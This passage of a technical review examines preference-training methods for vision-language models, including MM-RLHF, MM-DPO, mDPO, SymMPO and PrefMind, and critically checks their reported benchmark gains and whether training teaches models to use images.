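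If that model misreads the clock in the shop window, a reward model built from it will probably misread it too and miss the mistake. Developers of text chatbots dealt with weak reward models by repeatedly collecting new votes. Sun and colleagues thought this was expensive and might not help with images. Instead, they gave the reward model captions, along with annotated explanations for questions from A-OKVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about images. The penalties for wrong answers covered 22,000 questions with known answers.

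Sun and colleagues report a 60% improvement on MMHal-Bench "over other baselines" in their abstract, and repeat the figure in the version published in 2024. The figure is consistent with comparing the final 7-billion-parameter model, which scored about 2.1 out of 6, with the original LLaVA model, which scored 1.3. But the team had first retrained LLaVA on better instruction data, which raised the score to 1.8 before any training on human preferences. Preference training then added 0.3, a gain of about 15%.

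On MMBench, a set of nearly 3,000 multiple-choice questions about images, ordinary RLHF lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 52.1% to 48.9%. The version with captions and answer penalties scored 51.4%, still slightly below the starting accuracy. The 13-billion-parameter model rose from 57.5% to 60.1%. Sun and colleagues expect larger models to avoid the loss, but two model sizes are weak evidence for a trend.

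They also tried using the reward model's scores to discard 30%, 50% or 70% of LLaVA's instruction data, then trained by imitation on the rest. LLaVA-Bench scores came out between 81.2 and 81.8, compared with 81.0 for the original model, and the other benchmarks hardly changed. They suggest this may be because imitation never penalises the model's own bad answers, or because their reward model was too weak to choose good data. *LLaVA-Critic* (2024) gives the second explanation some support. It describes training a newer 7-billion-parameter model on the same images and questions, with scores from either the 2023 reward model or an AI judge, and the judge gave better results on five of six benchmarks.

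### MM-RLHF's 120,000 pairs

*MM-RLHF* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) attributes the limited progress since 2023 to the available data. Most human-annotated datasets had fewer than 10,000 samples, and reward models trained on photos and chat did poorly on charts or mathematics.

They started from over 10 million questions about images, along with video and safety material, and selected about 30,000 (23,763 about images, 4,235 about videos and 1,999 about safety). They grouped the images into 100 clusters by similarity and sampled from each cluster to keep the images varied. They kept repeated questions because the same question can need different answers for different images. For example, the answer to "Can I go in now?" can depend on which door is shown.

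Four large models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Qwen2-VL-72B and LLaVA-OneVision-72B) answered the image and safety questions, and three answered the video questions. The annotators therefore did not judge answers from the smaller models that the team later trained, whereas the crowdworkers in 2023 had judged answers from the model being trained.

More than 50 annotators worked for two months, with eight specialists checking quality. The annotators rated every answer on three five-level scales, for faithfulness to the image, helpfulness and ethics, and gave a short reason for each score. The answer "No, the sign says back at 5" would lose marks for faithfulness, even though its advice to the user is right. The annotators then ranked all the answers and explained the ranking. Annotating a question with long answers took over eight minutes on average.

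If all the answers were equally bad, the annotator wrote a correct one, and if all were equally good, the annotator copied one and added a deliberate error. The original and the altered copy make a useful pair because they differ in a fact but hardly at all in style. Any two answers with different ranks form a preference pair, so four answers yield up to six pairs. The whole set contains more than 120,000 pairs.

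### A reward model that learns from the reasons

The annotators' notes allowed Zhang and colleagues to train a reward model in two tasks at once. The model first writes a critique $c$ of an answer, and a scoring layer then computes the reward from the image, the question, the answer and the critique. The loss adds the two tasks together:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(c_t \mid c_{<t}, I, x, y)\Big] - \mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(I,x,y_w,c_w) - r(I,x,y_l,c_l)\big)\Big]$$

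The first term trains the model to imitate the human critique word by word. The second is the Bradley-Terry loss with the critique as an extra input. The human notes were terse, so GPT-4o expanded them under instructions to add no new claims. The scoring layer takes these expanded critiques as input during training and the model's own critiques when in use.

The team tested several versions on 170 pairs from about fifty questions in the same collection.

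| Version | Pairs correct | Questions with every pair correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (prompted) | 74% | 50% |
| Score only, no critique | 75% | 50% |
| Critique learned from the short notes | 79% | 57% |
| Critique learned from the expanded notes | 85% | 67% |
| Human critique supplied at test time | 93% | 87% |

The gap between 50% and 67% is only about eight questions, so its size is uncertain. The last row is more informative because it shows that the model scores an answer well once a person has pointed out what is wrong with it, so most of the difficulty lies in finding the error. On VL-RewardBench, the same reward model averaged 50.2%, compared with 43.0% for Qwen2-VL-72B and 62.4% for GPT-4o.

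### Dynamic reward scaling

Zhang and colleagues trained on all the pairs, including those between answers of nearly equal quality. Standard DPO uses one $\beta$ for every pair. Their version, MM-DPO, sets it from the gap $\delta = r(y_w) - r(y_l)$ between the reward model's two scores:

$$\beta(\delta) = \beta_{\text{ori}}\Big(1 + w\big(1 - e^{-k\delta}\big)\Big)$$

By default, $\beta_{\text{ori}} = 0.1$ and $w = k = 0.5$. If the reward model scores "No, you'll have to wait" 2 points higher than "Yes, go ahead", then $1 - e^{-1} = 0.63$ and $\beta$ is 0.132. If it scores one polite "No" 0.2 points higher than another, $\beta$ is 0.105. These settings keep $\beta$ between 0.1 and 0.15, whatever the gap.

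This changes the strength of training because the slope of the DPO loss depends on $\beta$. If $\Delta$ is the difference between the two log-ratios in the loss, the slope with respect to $\Delta$ has size $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$. At the start the model equals its reference, so $\Delta = 0$ and the size is $\beta/2$. The initial slope is therefore about 26% steeper for the clear pair than for the close one. A larger $\beta$ also makes the slope shrink sooner as $\Delta$ grows, which helps to prevent one obvious pair from dominating training.

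Other researchers had set such weights for text models using the trained model's own probabilities. Zhang and colleagues tried this and found no benefit. They suspect that either vision-language models' probabilities don't separate good answers from bad ones strongly enough to guide the weighting, or the human rankings contain too little noise for the weighting to matter.

### Where the 19.5% and 60% come from

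Zhang and colleagues' headline results are a 19.5% increase in conversational ability and a 60% improvement in safety for LLaVA-OneVision-7B, compared with the same model before training. Both are relative changes, not percentage points. They do not say how they averaged the scores, and in their introduction they give 11% and 57% instead. The abstract of the version published at the ICML conference no longer includes either pair.

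As a rough check, the mean of the seven conversation scores in their full results rises by 13.6%. Averaging the seven relative gains instead gives a higher figure, 29%, because the win rate on one benchmark, WildVision, more than doubled, from 15.2% to 37.2%. The mean of the other six scores rises by 9.4%. A fair reading is that scores improve by about 10% on most conversation tests.

The average rate of unsafe behaviour fell from 40.2% to 13.9%, a relative drop of 65%. The biggest falls came on two tests built from VLGuard, which also supplied training data. In one, the picture is harmless but the written instruction is harmful, so a model can refuse correctly without looking at the picture. Unsafe answers on that test fell from 60.4% to 10.6%. On the other test, where the picture itself is harmful, they fell from 80.1% to 24.2%.

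The model did worse on two tests that depend more on perception. It correctly identified dangerous objects and risks in 76% of cases, down from 82%. When attackers altered an image to make the model describe something else, they succeeded in 40% of cases, up from 37%. Much of the safety gain therefore seems to come from the model being more willing to refuse. That is useful to a developer, but a model that refused every request would also do very well on most of these tests.

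### Newer methods on newer models

Human data on this scale are still rare, and *MSRL* (2026) calls their "profound scarcity" a critical bottleneck. Much recent work tries to learn more from existing pairs. In *Generative RLHF-V*, Zhou, Ji and colleagues (2025) criticise score-only reward models for low accuracy and weak generalisation. They use reinforcement learning to train a reward model that infers what the person wanted before predicting the preference, then optimise the answering model against it.

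In *Beyond Reward Scoring*, Zou, Hong and colleagues (2026) train the answering model to judge answers itself. Their method, PrefMind, starts with two copies of one model, a Generator and a Critic. The Critic compares two answers and writes a critique, the Generator reads it and makes its own choice, and the Critic then revises. Each choice scores +1 if it matches the human label and −1 if it doesn't.

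The discussion can also change both models' rewards. Suppose the Critic first picks "Yes, go ahead", the Generator objects that it is only 2:40, and the Critic changes to "No, you'll have to wait". Both get an extra half point. If the Generator chooses correctly but its feedback leads the Critic from a right answer to a wrong one, the Generator finishes with −1 and the Critic with −2. When both finish with the right choice, the Generator rewrites the preferred answer, for example as "No, it reopens at 3, in about twenty minutes". The Critic then compares the rewrite with the original without being told which is which, and its choice determines the Generator's reward for writing.

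Zou and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen3-VL on 39,369 pairs, 30,000 about helpfulness and the rest about safety. They also ran six other methods on the same data, including PPO, the standard algorithm for RLHF, and Cat-PO, a preference method aimed at visual grounding. The table shows the change in points, averaged over eight tests of the final model's answers.

| Method | 2B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
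| DPO | +3.4 | −0.2 | +0.4 |
| PPO | +2.2 | +1.1 | +1.8 |
| GRPO | +4.3 | −0.4 | −1.7 |
| Cat-PO | −1.3 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| MM-DPO | −0.3 | −3.6 | +0.7 |
| Generative RLHF-V | −0.8 | +0.7 | +1.2 |
| PrefMind | +2.4 | +2.4 | +3.5 |

The six methods other than PrefMind improved the model in 11 of 18 cases, with a median change of 0.3 points. They were tested as rivals to the paper's own method, and the table gives no range over repeated runs, so the ranking deserves some caution. MM-DPO was also run without the MM-RLHF dataset, so its poor result at 4 billion parameters is weak evidence about that data. Still, the small gains are a reason to temper expectations based on the larger figures from 2023 and early 2025. One likely reason the gains are small is that the starting model, Qwen3-VL-Instruct, was already a finished assistant, so the table measures the effect of one more round of training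 after its developers' own.

The average gain is also spread unevenly across tests. At 4 billion parameters, about two-thirds of PrefMind's gain comes from three tests of open-ended conversation. At 8 billion, almost half comes from MM-SafetyBench, which tests resistance to harmful requests made with images, and less than a tenth comes from the two tests of general ability.

Safety training again led models to refuse. SIUO tests for risks that arise from an image and a text together. On this test, GRPO raised the 4-billion-parameter model's share of safe answers from 43.7% to 70.7%, but its share of effective answers fell from 92.2% to 24.0%, and the share that were both safe and effective fell from 40.7% to 9.6%. PrefMind raised the share that were both to 43.7%. MSSBench tests safety decisions that require visual context. No method changed the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models' scores on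 it by more than two points, even where MM-SafetyBench scores rose by 18.

*Safe RLHF-V* (2025) addresses the trade-off differently, by training one model on helpfulness preferences and another on safety preferences, then using the safety model to constrain the answers. In comparisons judged by GPT-4o, the resulting model was safer than one trained with ordinary RLHF and also beat one trained on helpfulness alone.

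Zou and colleagues suggest that PrefMind works because the Generator learns the reasons behind preferences, but their evidence is mixed. At 4 billion parameters, a single model prompted to play both Generator and Critic gained only 0.4 points, compared with 2.4 for two separate models, so the separation seems to matter. But the Critic's revised choices were less accurate than its first ones during training, so on average the discussion did not improve its judgement. PPO and GRPO also produced 4-billion-parameter models that picked the preferred answer more often than PrefMind's Generator but wrote worse answers, so choosing well between two answers and writing a good one are evidently separable skills.

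### Gains on hallucination, general questions and reasoning

The next table shows comparable results from before and after preference training. Graders and test versions differ between studies, so only the change within a column means much.

| Type of test | Sun and colleagues, 7B | Sun and colleagues, 13B | Zhang and colleagues, 7B | Zou and colleagues, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation (LLaVA-Bench) | 86.3 → 94.1 | 85.2 → 95.6 | 90.7 → 97.9 | 122.6 → 128.0 |
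| Hallucination (MMHal-Bench, 0 to 6) | 1.8 → 2.1 | – | 3.2 → 4.1 | – |
| General questions | 52.1 → 51.4 (MMBench) | 57.5 → 60.1 (MMBench) | 61.8 → 62.6 (MMStar) | 72.6 → 73.1 (MM-Vet) |
| Reasoning | 28.3 → 24.2 (MMBench logic) | 25.8 → 29.2 (MMBench logic) | 16.4 → 18.5 (MathVerse) | – |

Conversation scores improve every time, by five to ten points. LLaVA-Bench scores can exceed 100 because the grader rates each answer relative to one written by a text-only GPT-4.

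In the MM-RLHF experiment, the average grade on MMHal-Bench, a hallucination benchmark, rose by 0.86, but the share of answers with a hallucination stayed at 38.54% (37 of 96). Other hallucination measures improved slightly. The share of object mentions that were false fell from 8.5% to 7.7%, and accuracy on yes/no questions about whether an object is present rose by up to one point.

On general questions, LLaVA-OneVision-7B gained less than one percentage point on each of four benchmarks and lost between 0.6 and 1.4 points on three tests with real-world, often high-resolution, images. Zhang and colleagues attribute the lack of progress on those three tests to their data containing few such images. The exceptions are a gain of seven points on OCRBench, which tests reading text in images, and a gain of 13 points on the Chinese version of MMBench for a much smaller model, InternVL2-1B.

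The change in reasoning scores depended on the prompt. On MathVista, a test of mathematics with images, the 7-billion-parameter model gained 2.5 and 2.3 points with two prompts and lost 0.3 points with a third. This pattern could come from a change in how the model lays out its working as easily as from better reasoning.

### Other causes for the same gains

None of these before-and-after comparisons shows by itself that the images in the feedback caused the gain. In MM-RLHF, the preferred answers often came from models ten times the size of the one being trained. DPO made those answers more likely, and for most models the team added a supervised loss, which normally trains the model to imitate the preferred answer. The 7-billion-parameter model could have learned the larger models' style and knowledge from the text of those answers alone.

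One experiment by Zhang and colleagues is consistent with this. They had the 7-billion-parameter model write eight answers to each question, ranked these with a reward model and trained on the resulting pairs. The gains were far smaller than with the human-ranked set. They conclude that small models cannot yet improve themselves, and that human annotation is worth its cost. But the two training sets differ in the source of the answers as well as the ranking, so the larger models' answers may account for much of the difference.

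Scores may also rise because of how answers are graded. Sun and colleagues note that automated graders may favor the longer answers that RLHF produces, even though these tend to contain more hallucinations. LLaVA-Bench scores can therefore rise because answers are longer or better organized, without any change in what the model recognizes in the image.

Tests that require the image rule out some of these causes, but they don't show that the pictures in the training pairs produced the gain. A model cannot read a sign on OCRBench without the picture, so a seven-point gain there shows that the trained model got more out of its visual input or reported it in a form that the test accepts. Zhang and colleagues kept the image encoder frozen, so the visual features were the same before and after training, and only the way the rest of the model used them could change. Practice at giving short, exact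 answers could help on such a test, and a model could get that practice from the text of the pairs. A second training run on the same 120,000 pairs without the pictures would show how much of the gain came from the text, but Zhang and colleagues report no such run.

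## Does preference training teach the model to use the image?

MM-RLHF has no comparison run trained without images, but *MDPO* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) includes one on a smaller dataset. It used DPO to train Bunny-v1.0-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, on 10,000 preference pairs about images, then repeated the training on the same questions and answers with every image removed. On MMHal-Bench, the version trained without images scored about the same or slightly better. The pairs came from Silkie, a collection of answers by 12 vision-language models, with preferences supplied by an AI judge rather than people.

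Ordinary DPO raised Bunny's average score only from 2.11 to 2.28 out of 6, a total of about 16 points across 96 questions. Because that gain was so small, this control can't show how much the images would add to a larger one. A lack of data alone doesn't explain the small gain, since DPO did no better when Wang and colleagues used more preference pairs.

### How the loss can fall without the image

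The DPO loss depends on how much training has changed the probability of each answer. Suppose training multiplies the old probability of every answer by a factor $e^{g(x,y)}$, where $g$ depends on the question and the wording of the answer but not on the photo:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid I,x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid I,x)\, e^{g(x,y)}}{N(I,x)}$$

$N(I,x)$ rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. Both answers in a pair share a photo, so $N$ cancels in the DPO loss, which becomes

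$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[g(x,y_w) - g(x,y_l)]\big)$$

The image has disappeared, so a text-only shortcut is enough to keep lowering this loss.

$\pi_{\text{ref}}$ retains the old model's ability to read a clock, but a large $g$ can outweigh it. Suppose the clock shows 3:10, ten minutes after the shop should have reopened, and the old model correctly assigns "Yes, go ahead" 20 times the probability of "No, you'll have to wait". If $g$ is 4 for "No" and −1 for "Yes", training multiplies the odds of "No" by $e^5$, about 148, so the new model answers "No" about seven times as often as "Yes".

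Using the image lowers the loss further when the text alone doesn't determine which response is preferred. When the text alone predicts most of the preferences, the model may learn to ignore the image. Wang and colleagues give examples from Bunny after ordinary DPO, in which the model often accepted a question's false claim about the image or answered with an educated guess.

### A second comparison, between two images

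Their remedy, mDPO, keeps the DPO loss and adds two more. Let $\ell(I,y)$ stand for the log-ratio in the DPO formula, which measures how much training has raised the log-probability of answer $y$ for image $I$:

$$\ell(I,y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid I,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid I,x)}$$

The first added loss is the image comparison introduced earlier. It holds the chosen answer fixed, contrasts the original image $I_w$ with a degraded copy $I_l$, and leaves out the $Z$ term even though it doesn't cancel. The second added loss is an anchor on the chosen answer. It is needed because ordinary DPO rewards only the gap between the two answers, and Wang and colleagues observed that the chosen answer often became less likely during training while the rejected one fell even faster. The full loss for one pair is

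$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mDPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta[\ell(I_w,y_w) - \ell(I_w,y_l)]\big) - \log\sigma\big(\beta[\ell(I_w,y_w) - \ell(I_l,y_w)]\big) - \log\sigma\big(\beta\,\ell(I_w,y_w) - \delta\big)$$

with $\beta = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0$ in their experiments.

For the photo with the clock at 2:40, suppose training has given "No, you'll have to wait" a log-ratio of 4 and "Yes, go ahead" a log-ratio of −1. The gap is 5, so the first loss is $-\log\sigma(0.5) = 0.47$, which is progress by the standard of ordinary DPO. Now suppose "No" has a log-ratio of 3.8 with a degraded photo that no longer shows the clock. The gap between the images is only 0.2, so the second loss is $-\log\sigma(0.02) = 0.68$. A model that ignores the image gets 0.69, because its two log-ratios are equal. The second loss is high because training raised the probability of "No" almost as much without the clock as with it.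 For this loss to fall to 0.47 as well, the log-ratio for the degraded photo would have to fall to −1.

The anchor adds 0.51 in this example. If the log-ratios for the two answers were −2 and −7, the first loss would still be 0.47, but the anchor would rise to 0.80 because the better answer had become less likely than before training.

Log-ratios measure change, so the image loss tests whether training has made the answer depend more on the image. Before preference training, a model has a loss of 0.69 however well it reads clocks, so a loss of 0.69 doesn't prove that a model doesn't use the image.

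### What mDPO gained and lost

The table shows Bunny's results. The last two rows come from AMBER's test of free descriptions.

| Measure | Before training | DPO | mDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMHal-Bench score (0 to 6) | 2.11 | 2.28 | 2.96 |
| MMHal-Bench answers with a hallucination | 58% | 56% | 42% |
| AMBER descriptions with a hallucination | 64.9% | 58.9% | 37.7% |
| Annotated objects mentioned (coverage) | 75.6% | 74.1% | 67.4% |

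Domain experts also compared the DPO and mDPO answers on MMHal-Bench and judged mDPO's answer at least as good in 89% of cases.

Wang and colleagues call the loss of coverage minor, but it is eight points, and some of the fall in hallucination may come from the model describing less. Coverage does not always fall. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, it rose slightly, from 51.8% to 52.4%. But that model's MMHal-Bench score also rose less, from 2.19 to 2.39, while ordinary DPO lowered it to 2.14.

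About half of mDPO's advantage over DPO on MMHal-Bench, with Bunny as the model, comes from the 12 questions in one category, which contain a false premise about the picture. An example would be "What colour is the shopkeeper's hat?" about a photo with no shopkeeper. The average grade on these questions was 0.83 before training, 1.50 after DPO and 4.17 after mDPO. The model became much better at checking a question's claims against the picture, which is an important part of context understanding. Counting also improved, from 2.33 to 3.50, but the grade fell from 3.92 to 3.08 on questions about the attributes of objects and from 2.17 to 2.00 on comparisons.

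The image comparison improved the score more than the anchor did. Training with the DPO loss, the image comparison and the anchor gave a score of 2.96. Removing the image comparison lowered it to 2.36, while removing the anchor lowered it to 2.50. Adding both to the DPO loss improved the score by more than the sum of their separate effects.

How the image is degraded also matters. The best version came from "randomly cropping less than 20% of the original image", which could mean keeping less than a fifth of the picture or cutting less than a fifth away. Elsewhere Wang and colleagues write that these crops contain too little visual information, which suggests that only a small fragment remains, but also that they have parts erased, which suggests that most of the picture remains. Keeping a fragment makes more sense for the loss. A fragment of the shop photo would rarely show both the clock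 and the sign, so it wouldn't support "No, you'll have to wait". If only a strip were missing, both would often still be visible, and training would wrongly make the correct answer less likely for that picture.

Crops of 20% to 50% scored almost as well on MMHal-Bench (2.92) but worse on Object HalBench, where 33.7% of responses contained a false object, compared with 27.0% for the smaller range. Using an unrelated photo as the rejected image gave 2.81 and 40.7%. Wang and colleagues think unrelated photos are too easy to reject. A crop is also fairly easy to reject, since a model can detect that most of the shop is missing without learning to read a clock.

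### Mixed results when others retrained mDPO

As baselines for their own methods, several teams have since trained both DPO and mDPO on the same data. Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization*, used 21,400 questions about images, with answer pairs that language models built by checking responses against a caption. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies*, used the same collection with newer models. *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization* used about 5,000 human-corrected pairs from RLHF-V.

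| Source | Model | Measure | DPO | mDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | MMHal-Bench score | 2.44 | 2.71 |
| Liu and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Object HalBench responses with a false object (lower is better) | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| Deng and colleagues | LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave-7B | Average of five benchmarks | 60.3 | 61.6 |
| Deng and colleagues | LLaVA-OneVision-7B | Average of five benchmarks | 65.0 | 65.7 |
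| *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization* | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Average relative gain | +21.1% | +0.2% |
| *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization* | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Average relative gain | +3.9% | −1.2% |

The last two rows are close to a failed replication. mDPO also did worse than DPO on a third model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The averages exaggerate the difference, because nearly half of DPO's 21.1% comes from one measure on HallusionBench, a test of visual illusions and language-driven errors. Accuracy on that measure rose from 12.3% to 22.6%. But the individual results also favor DPO. On MMHal-Bench, LLaVA-1.5-7B hallucinated in 37.5% of answers after DPO and 49.8% after mDPO.

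The rerun may not have copied mDPO faithfully, because a later comparison in the same paper describes mDPO's rejected image as corrupted by diffusion noise rather than cropped. All three teams also had rival methods to promote, though the other two reported better results for mDPO. At most, these reruns support a modest average benefit that depends on the data and the rejected images.

Some of the benefit may come from anchor losses rather than from comparing images. When Deng and colleagues trained their image-comparison method without its anchor losses, its average score on five benchmarks fell from 63.4 to 61.2, a larger drop than removing any other component caused. mDPO has an anchor and ordinary DPO doesn't, so comparing the two can't separate the anchor's effect from the effect of comparing images.

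Deng and colleagues also tested the image loss in place of the DPO loss. It scored 1.97 points lower with one set of contrast images and 0.56 lower with another. They blame the missing $Z$ term, which shifts the target by a different unknown amount for each pair of images. This is plausible, but the experiment also switched from comparing answers to comparing images, so it can't isolate the effect of the missing term. The results do suggest that the image loss works better as an addition to DPO than as a replacement.

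### Answer pairs that swap with the photo

Liu and colleagues avoid the missing term by changing the data. Their method, SymMPO, finds a second photo that resembles the first and obtains a good answer for it. Training then compares the two answers for each photo separately. For the door at 2:40, "No, you'll have to wait" should beat "Yes, go ahead", and for the same door at 3:10, the order is reversed.

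This design also removes the text-only shortcut. Suppose again that training changes the answers by factors that ignore the photo, and let $\Delta$ be the amount by which it favours "No" over "Yes". The two comparisons together have the loss

$$-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta) - \log\sigma(-\beta\Delta) \;\geq\; 2\log 2 \approx 1.39$$

With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\Delta = 5$, the first term is 0.47 and the second is 0.97, for a total of 1.45. This is worse than the 1.39 for a model with no preference. The model can get below 1.39 only if its preference changes with the photo, which is the second half of the definition of context understanding.

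The full SymMPO method still includes the ordinary DPO loss, which leaves the shortcut available. It also has an anchor and a small term that keeps the two preference gaps similar. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, SymMPO scored 2.89 on MMHal-Bench, compared with 2.71 for mDPO and 2.44 for DPO. Its advantage was small on MMStar, where questions need the picture and it scored 34.8%, compared with 34.2% for mDPO and 33.4% for DPO. On Object HalBench, 19.5% of SymMPO's responses contained a false object, slightly better than mDPO's 19.9% but clearly worse than DPO's result. Liu and colleagues suspect that the captions behind their training pairs describe scenes and objects but miss fine details.

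In the ablation, removing the swapped comparisons lowered the MMHal-Bench score from 2.89 to 2.53. Removing the small term, which has a weight of only 0.0001, lowered it more, to 2.40. That term probably doesn't matter more than the swapped comparisons, which are the method's main idea, so differences of a few tenths on this benchmark may be noise and are weak evidence of which component works.

### Closer contrasts

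Two similar photos can still differ in lighting, background and many other details, any of which might reveal the answer. Deng and colleagues instead edit the original photo. One model plans a small change, an image editor makes it, and a vision-language model checks the result. For the shop door, an editor could move the clock's hands from 2:40 to 3:10 without changing anything else. The team's 19,453 edited photos had an average CLIP similarity score of 94.7 with the originals, compared with 72.9 for images generated from text.

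The IC-VCO training method places both photos in the same prompt and adds an instruction such as "respond based on the first image". Both answers then share the same input, so $Z$ cancels. A second part of the training uses one photo at a time, as in normal use. When the model prefers the right answer more strongly with both photos than with one, an extra loss pulls its one-photo preference towards the two-photo level.

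Across two models and two sources of contrast images, IC-VCO scored between 0.7 and 3.0 points higher than DPO on the five-benchmark average. The clearest difference was on BLINK, which covers 14 visual perception tasks. When the contrast images were edited photos, IC-VCO raised LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave-7B's accuracy on BLINK from 45.1% to 49.4%, while DPO lowered it to 44.7%. But on AMBER's questions about relations between objects, IC-VCO lowered the model's accuracy from 74.5% to 70.5%, while DPO raised it to 76.2%. Deng and colleagues suggest this is partly because only 828 of the edits changed a relation. A model trained this way seems to learn the kinds of difference that the edits contain.

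Another way to make the contrast more demanding is to use several rejected images at once. MISP-DPO, the method in *Importance Sampling*, ranks the right photo above a set of wrong ones:

$$P(I_w \text{ first}) = \frac{e^{r(I_w,x,y_w)}}{e^{r(I_w,x,y_w)} + \sum_i e^{r(I_l^{\,i},x,y_w)}}$$

For each training example, the method selects three photos that differ from the original in different respects, such as the object, its colour or the layout. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, training with these photos gave an average relative gain of 30.1%, compared with 21.1% for DPO. On the newer Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the gain was 5.4%, compared with 3.9% for DPO. With three random photos, the result was close to DPO's on LLaVA and slightly below the starting model on Qwen, so adding images helped Qwen only when they were well chosen.

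*MCM-DPO* (Fu, Huangfu and colleagues, 2025) applies image contrasts to alt-text, the short descriptions of online pictures that screen readers read aloud to blind users. Good alt-text depends on the post as well as the picture. In one example, the name "Elsa" appears only in the text of the post. The method swaps the picture, the post and the description for worse ones, separately and in every combination, giving seven losses.

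On Pinterest posts, the CIDEr score for similarity between the model's descriptions and the users' own alt-text was 157.7 after DPO, 183.9 after mDPO and 208.0 after MCM-DPO. People preferred MCM-DPO's description to DPO's in 39% of cases and preferred DPO's in 10%. In a separate hallucination experiment, MCM-DPO lowered the share of AMBER descriptions with a false statement from 48.6% to 27.9%, compared with 38.9% for DPO, and coverage stayed at 61%. So image contrasts can reduce hallucination without making the model mention fewer objects.

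In the alt-text task, even a crude rejected image worked well. A heavily noised copy of the photo gave the best CIDEr score, 208.0, but a completely black image reached 200.4, and a rotated copy, which keeps nearly all the content, reached only 191.4. A model can tell a photo from a black rectangle just by detecting that a picture is there. Much of the benefit of contrasting images in this task may therefore come from discouraging descriptions that ignore the picture, rather than from teaching the model to see finer detail.

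### Training on grey rectangles

All these methods compare one loss with another, usually with images present throughout. In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examine how much a model would have learned without the images, as the 2024 control did. Instead of human preferences, they use a program that checks the model's final answer against the correct one. In their main experiments, half of the reward depends on correctness and half on following the required format. They train with GRPO, sampling five answers to each question.

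They first trained four versions of Qwen2.5-VL-3B on Geometry3K, a set of geometry problems with diagrams, using only correctness as the reward. The versions differed in what accompanied each problem during training. The table shows accuracy gains in percentage points, averaged over three runs. Before training, the model got 17.5% of the problems right with the diagrams and 6.8% without them.

| Input during training | Gain when tested with diagrams | Gain when tested without |
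|---|---|---|
| Real diagram | +23.8 | +3.6 |
| Caption of the diagram | +17.1 | +3.7 |
| No image | +13.7 | +4.4 |
| Grey rectangle | +12.5 | +3.2 |

A model trained with grey rectangles in place of the diagrams gained about half as much as one trained with the diagrams. For models with 7 billion parameters, the figure was 78%. On the 497 test problems where the original model already gave a readable answer, training with grey rectangles still produced 51% of the gain from training with diagrams, so the improvement did not come only from learning the right answer format.

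The last column shows that the gains nearly vanish when the test has no diagrams. The blind-trained models therefore use images at test time, even though they improved by training without them. Ye and colleagues' explanation is that the original model could solve some of the problems without seeing the diagram, so training could reward and reinforce whatever produced those answers. Better calculation habits, for example, would earn a reward on those problems and would help even more once a diagram supplied the missing lengths and angles.

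Two further tests measured what the diagrams added, using pairs of plots that differ in one fact. A model had to get both plots in a pair right. When an arrow marked the point to read, training with real diagrams raised accuracy by 14.3 points and training with grey ones raised it by 13.8. Neither kind of training helped much when the question only named the point and the model had to find it. Accuracy then rose by 1.8 points with real diagrams and fell by 2.8 with grey ones.

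This skill declined in two longer runs of 400 steps with real diagrams. Accuracy at finding named points fell from 45.5% to 40.7% and 41.3%, while accuracy on Geometry3K rose to 43.6% and 45.3%. These runs also differed from the shorter ones in other respects, including a trainable image encoder, so the length of training may not be the cause. They show that a model's score on problems with diagrams can rise even as it gets worse at reading the diagrams.

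### A task that cannot be solved blind

Ye and colleagues then built a task that can't be solved without the image. Each image is a plot with 8 or 12 labelled points, and a typical question is "Consider the point with the smallest y-coordinate. What is its x-coordinate?" Many plots have a twin in which the lowest point has moved sideways, so the same question has a different answer.

Before training, they sampled 46,080 answers from a 7-billion-parameter model without the images, and only 133 were correct. This leaves GRPO with almost nothing to learn from. If the chance of a correct answer is $p$, a group of five contains both right and wrong answers with probability

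$$1 - p^5 - (1-p)^5$$

If the model has a probability $p = 0.003$ of answering correctly without the image, 1.5% of groups of five answers would contain both correct and incorrect answers. In every other group, all five answers get the same mark for correctness, so correctness gives no reason to favour one over another. With the image, $p$ might be 0.4, and 91% of the groups would contain both correct and incorrect answers.

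The results differed sharply from those on Geometry3K. On harder plots with 20 points, training with real images raised accuracy from 42.5% to 74.0% after 30 steps and to 87.5% after 100. Training with grey rectangles instead produced almost no gain. Across four pairs of runs, the model trained on real images was on average 35 percentage points more accurate after 30 steps, with little variation between runs.

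A third version kept the real images but added a detailed caption to each prompt, from which the model could work out the answer. Its training scores were just as high, with at least 97% of answers correct by step 30. But when tested with images alone, it had gained only 12.0 points, compared with 32.3 for the version without captions. So even when the training data includes images, the model can earn the reward without learning to find the answer in them if the prompt text also gives it.

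The skill transferred to some related tasks. Accuracy at finding named points in plots made independently of the training data rose from 76.8% to 94.8%, but accuracy at reading marked plots and tables in other formats changed by at most 5.3 points. The whole experiment uses artificial plots, so it provides no direct evidence about photos of shop doors.

Training only on such plots lowered accuracy on a broad set of ordinary image questions from 50.9% to 41.9%. Training on a mixture of one-third plots and two-thirds ordinary questions avoided this loss, with accuracy at 51.9%, and kept more than 80% of the gain on the 20-point plots. Training on ordinary questions alone produced no gain on those plots.

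### Which tests and training pairs need the image

Ye and colleagues also measured how much established benchmarks depend on their images. They compared a model's accuracy with images, $a_{\text{image}}$, and without them, $a_{\text{blind}}$, after subtracting the accuracy $c$ that guessing would give:

$$\rho = \frac{a_{\text{blind}} - c}{a_{\text{image}} - c}$$

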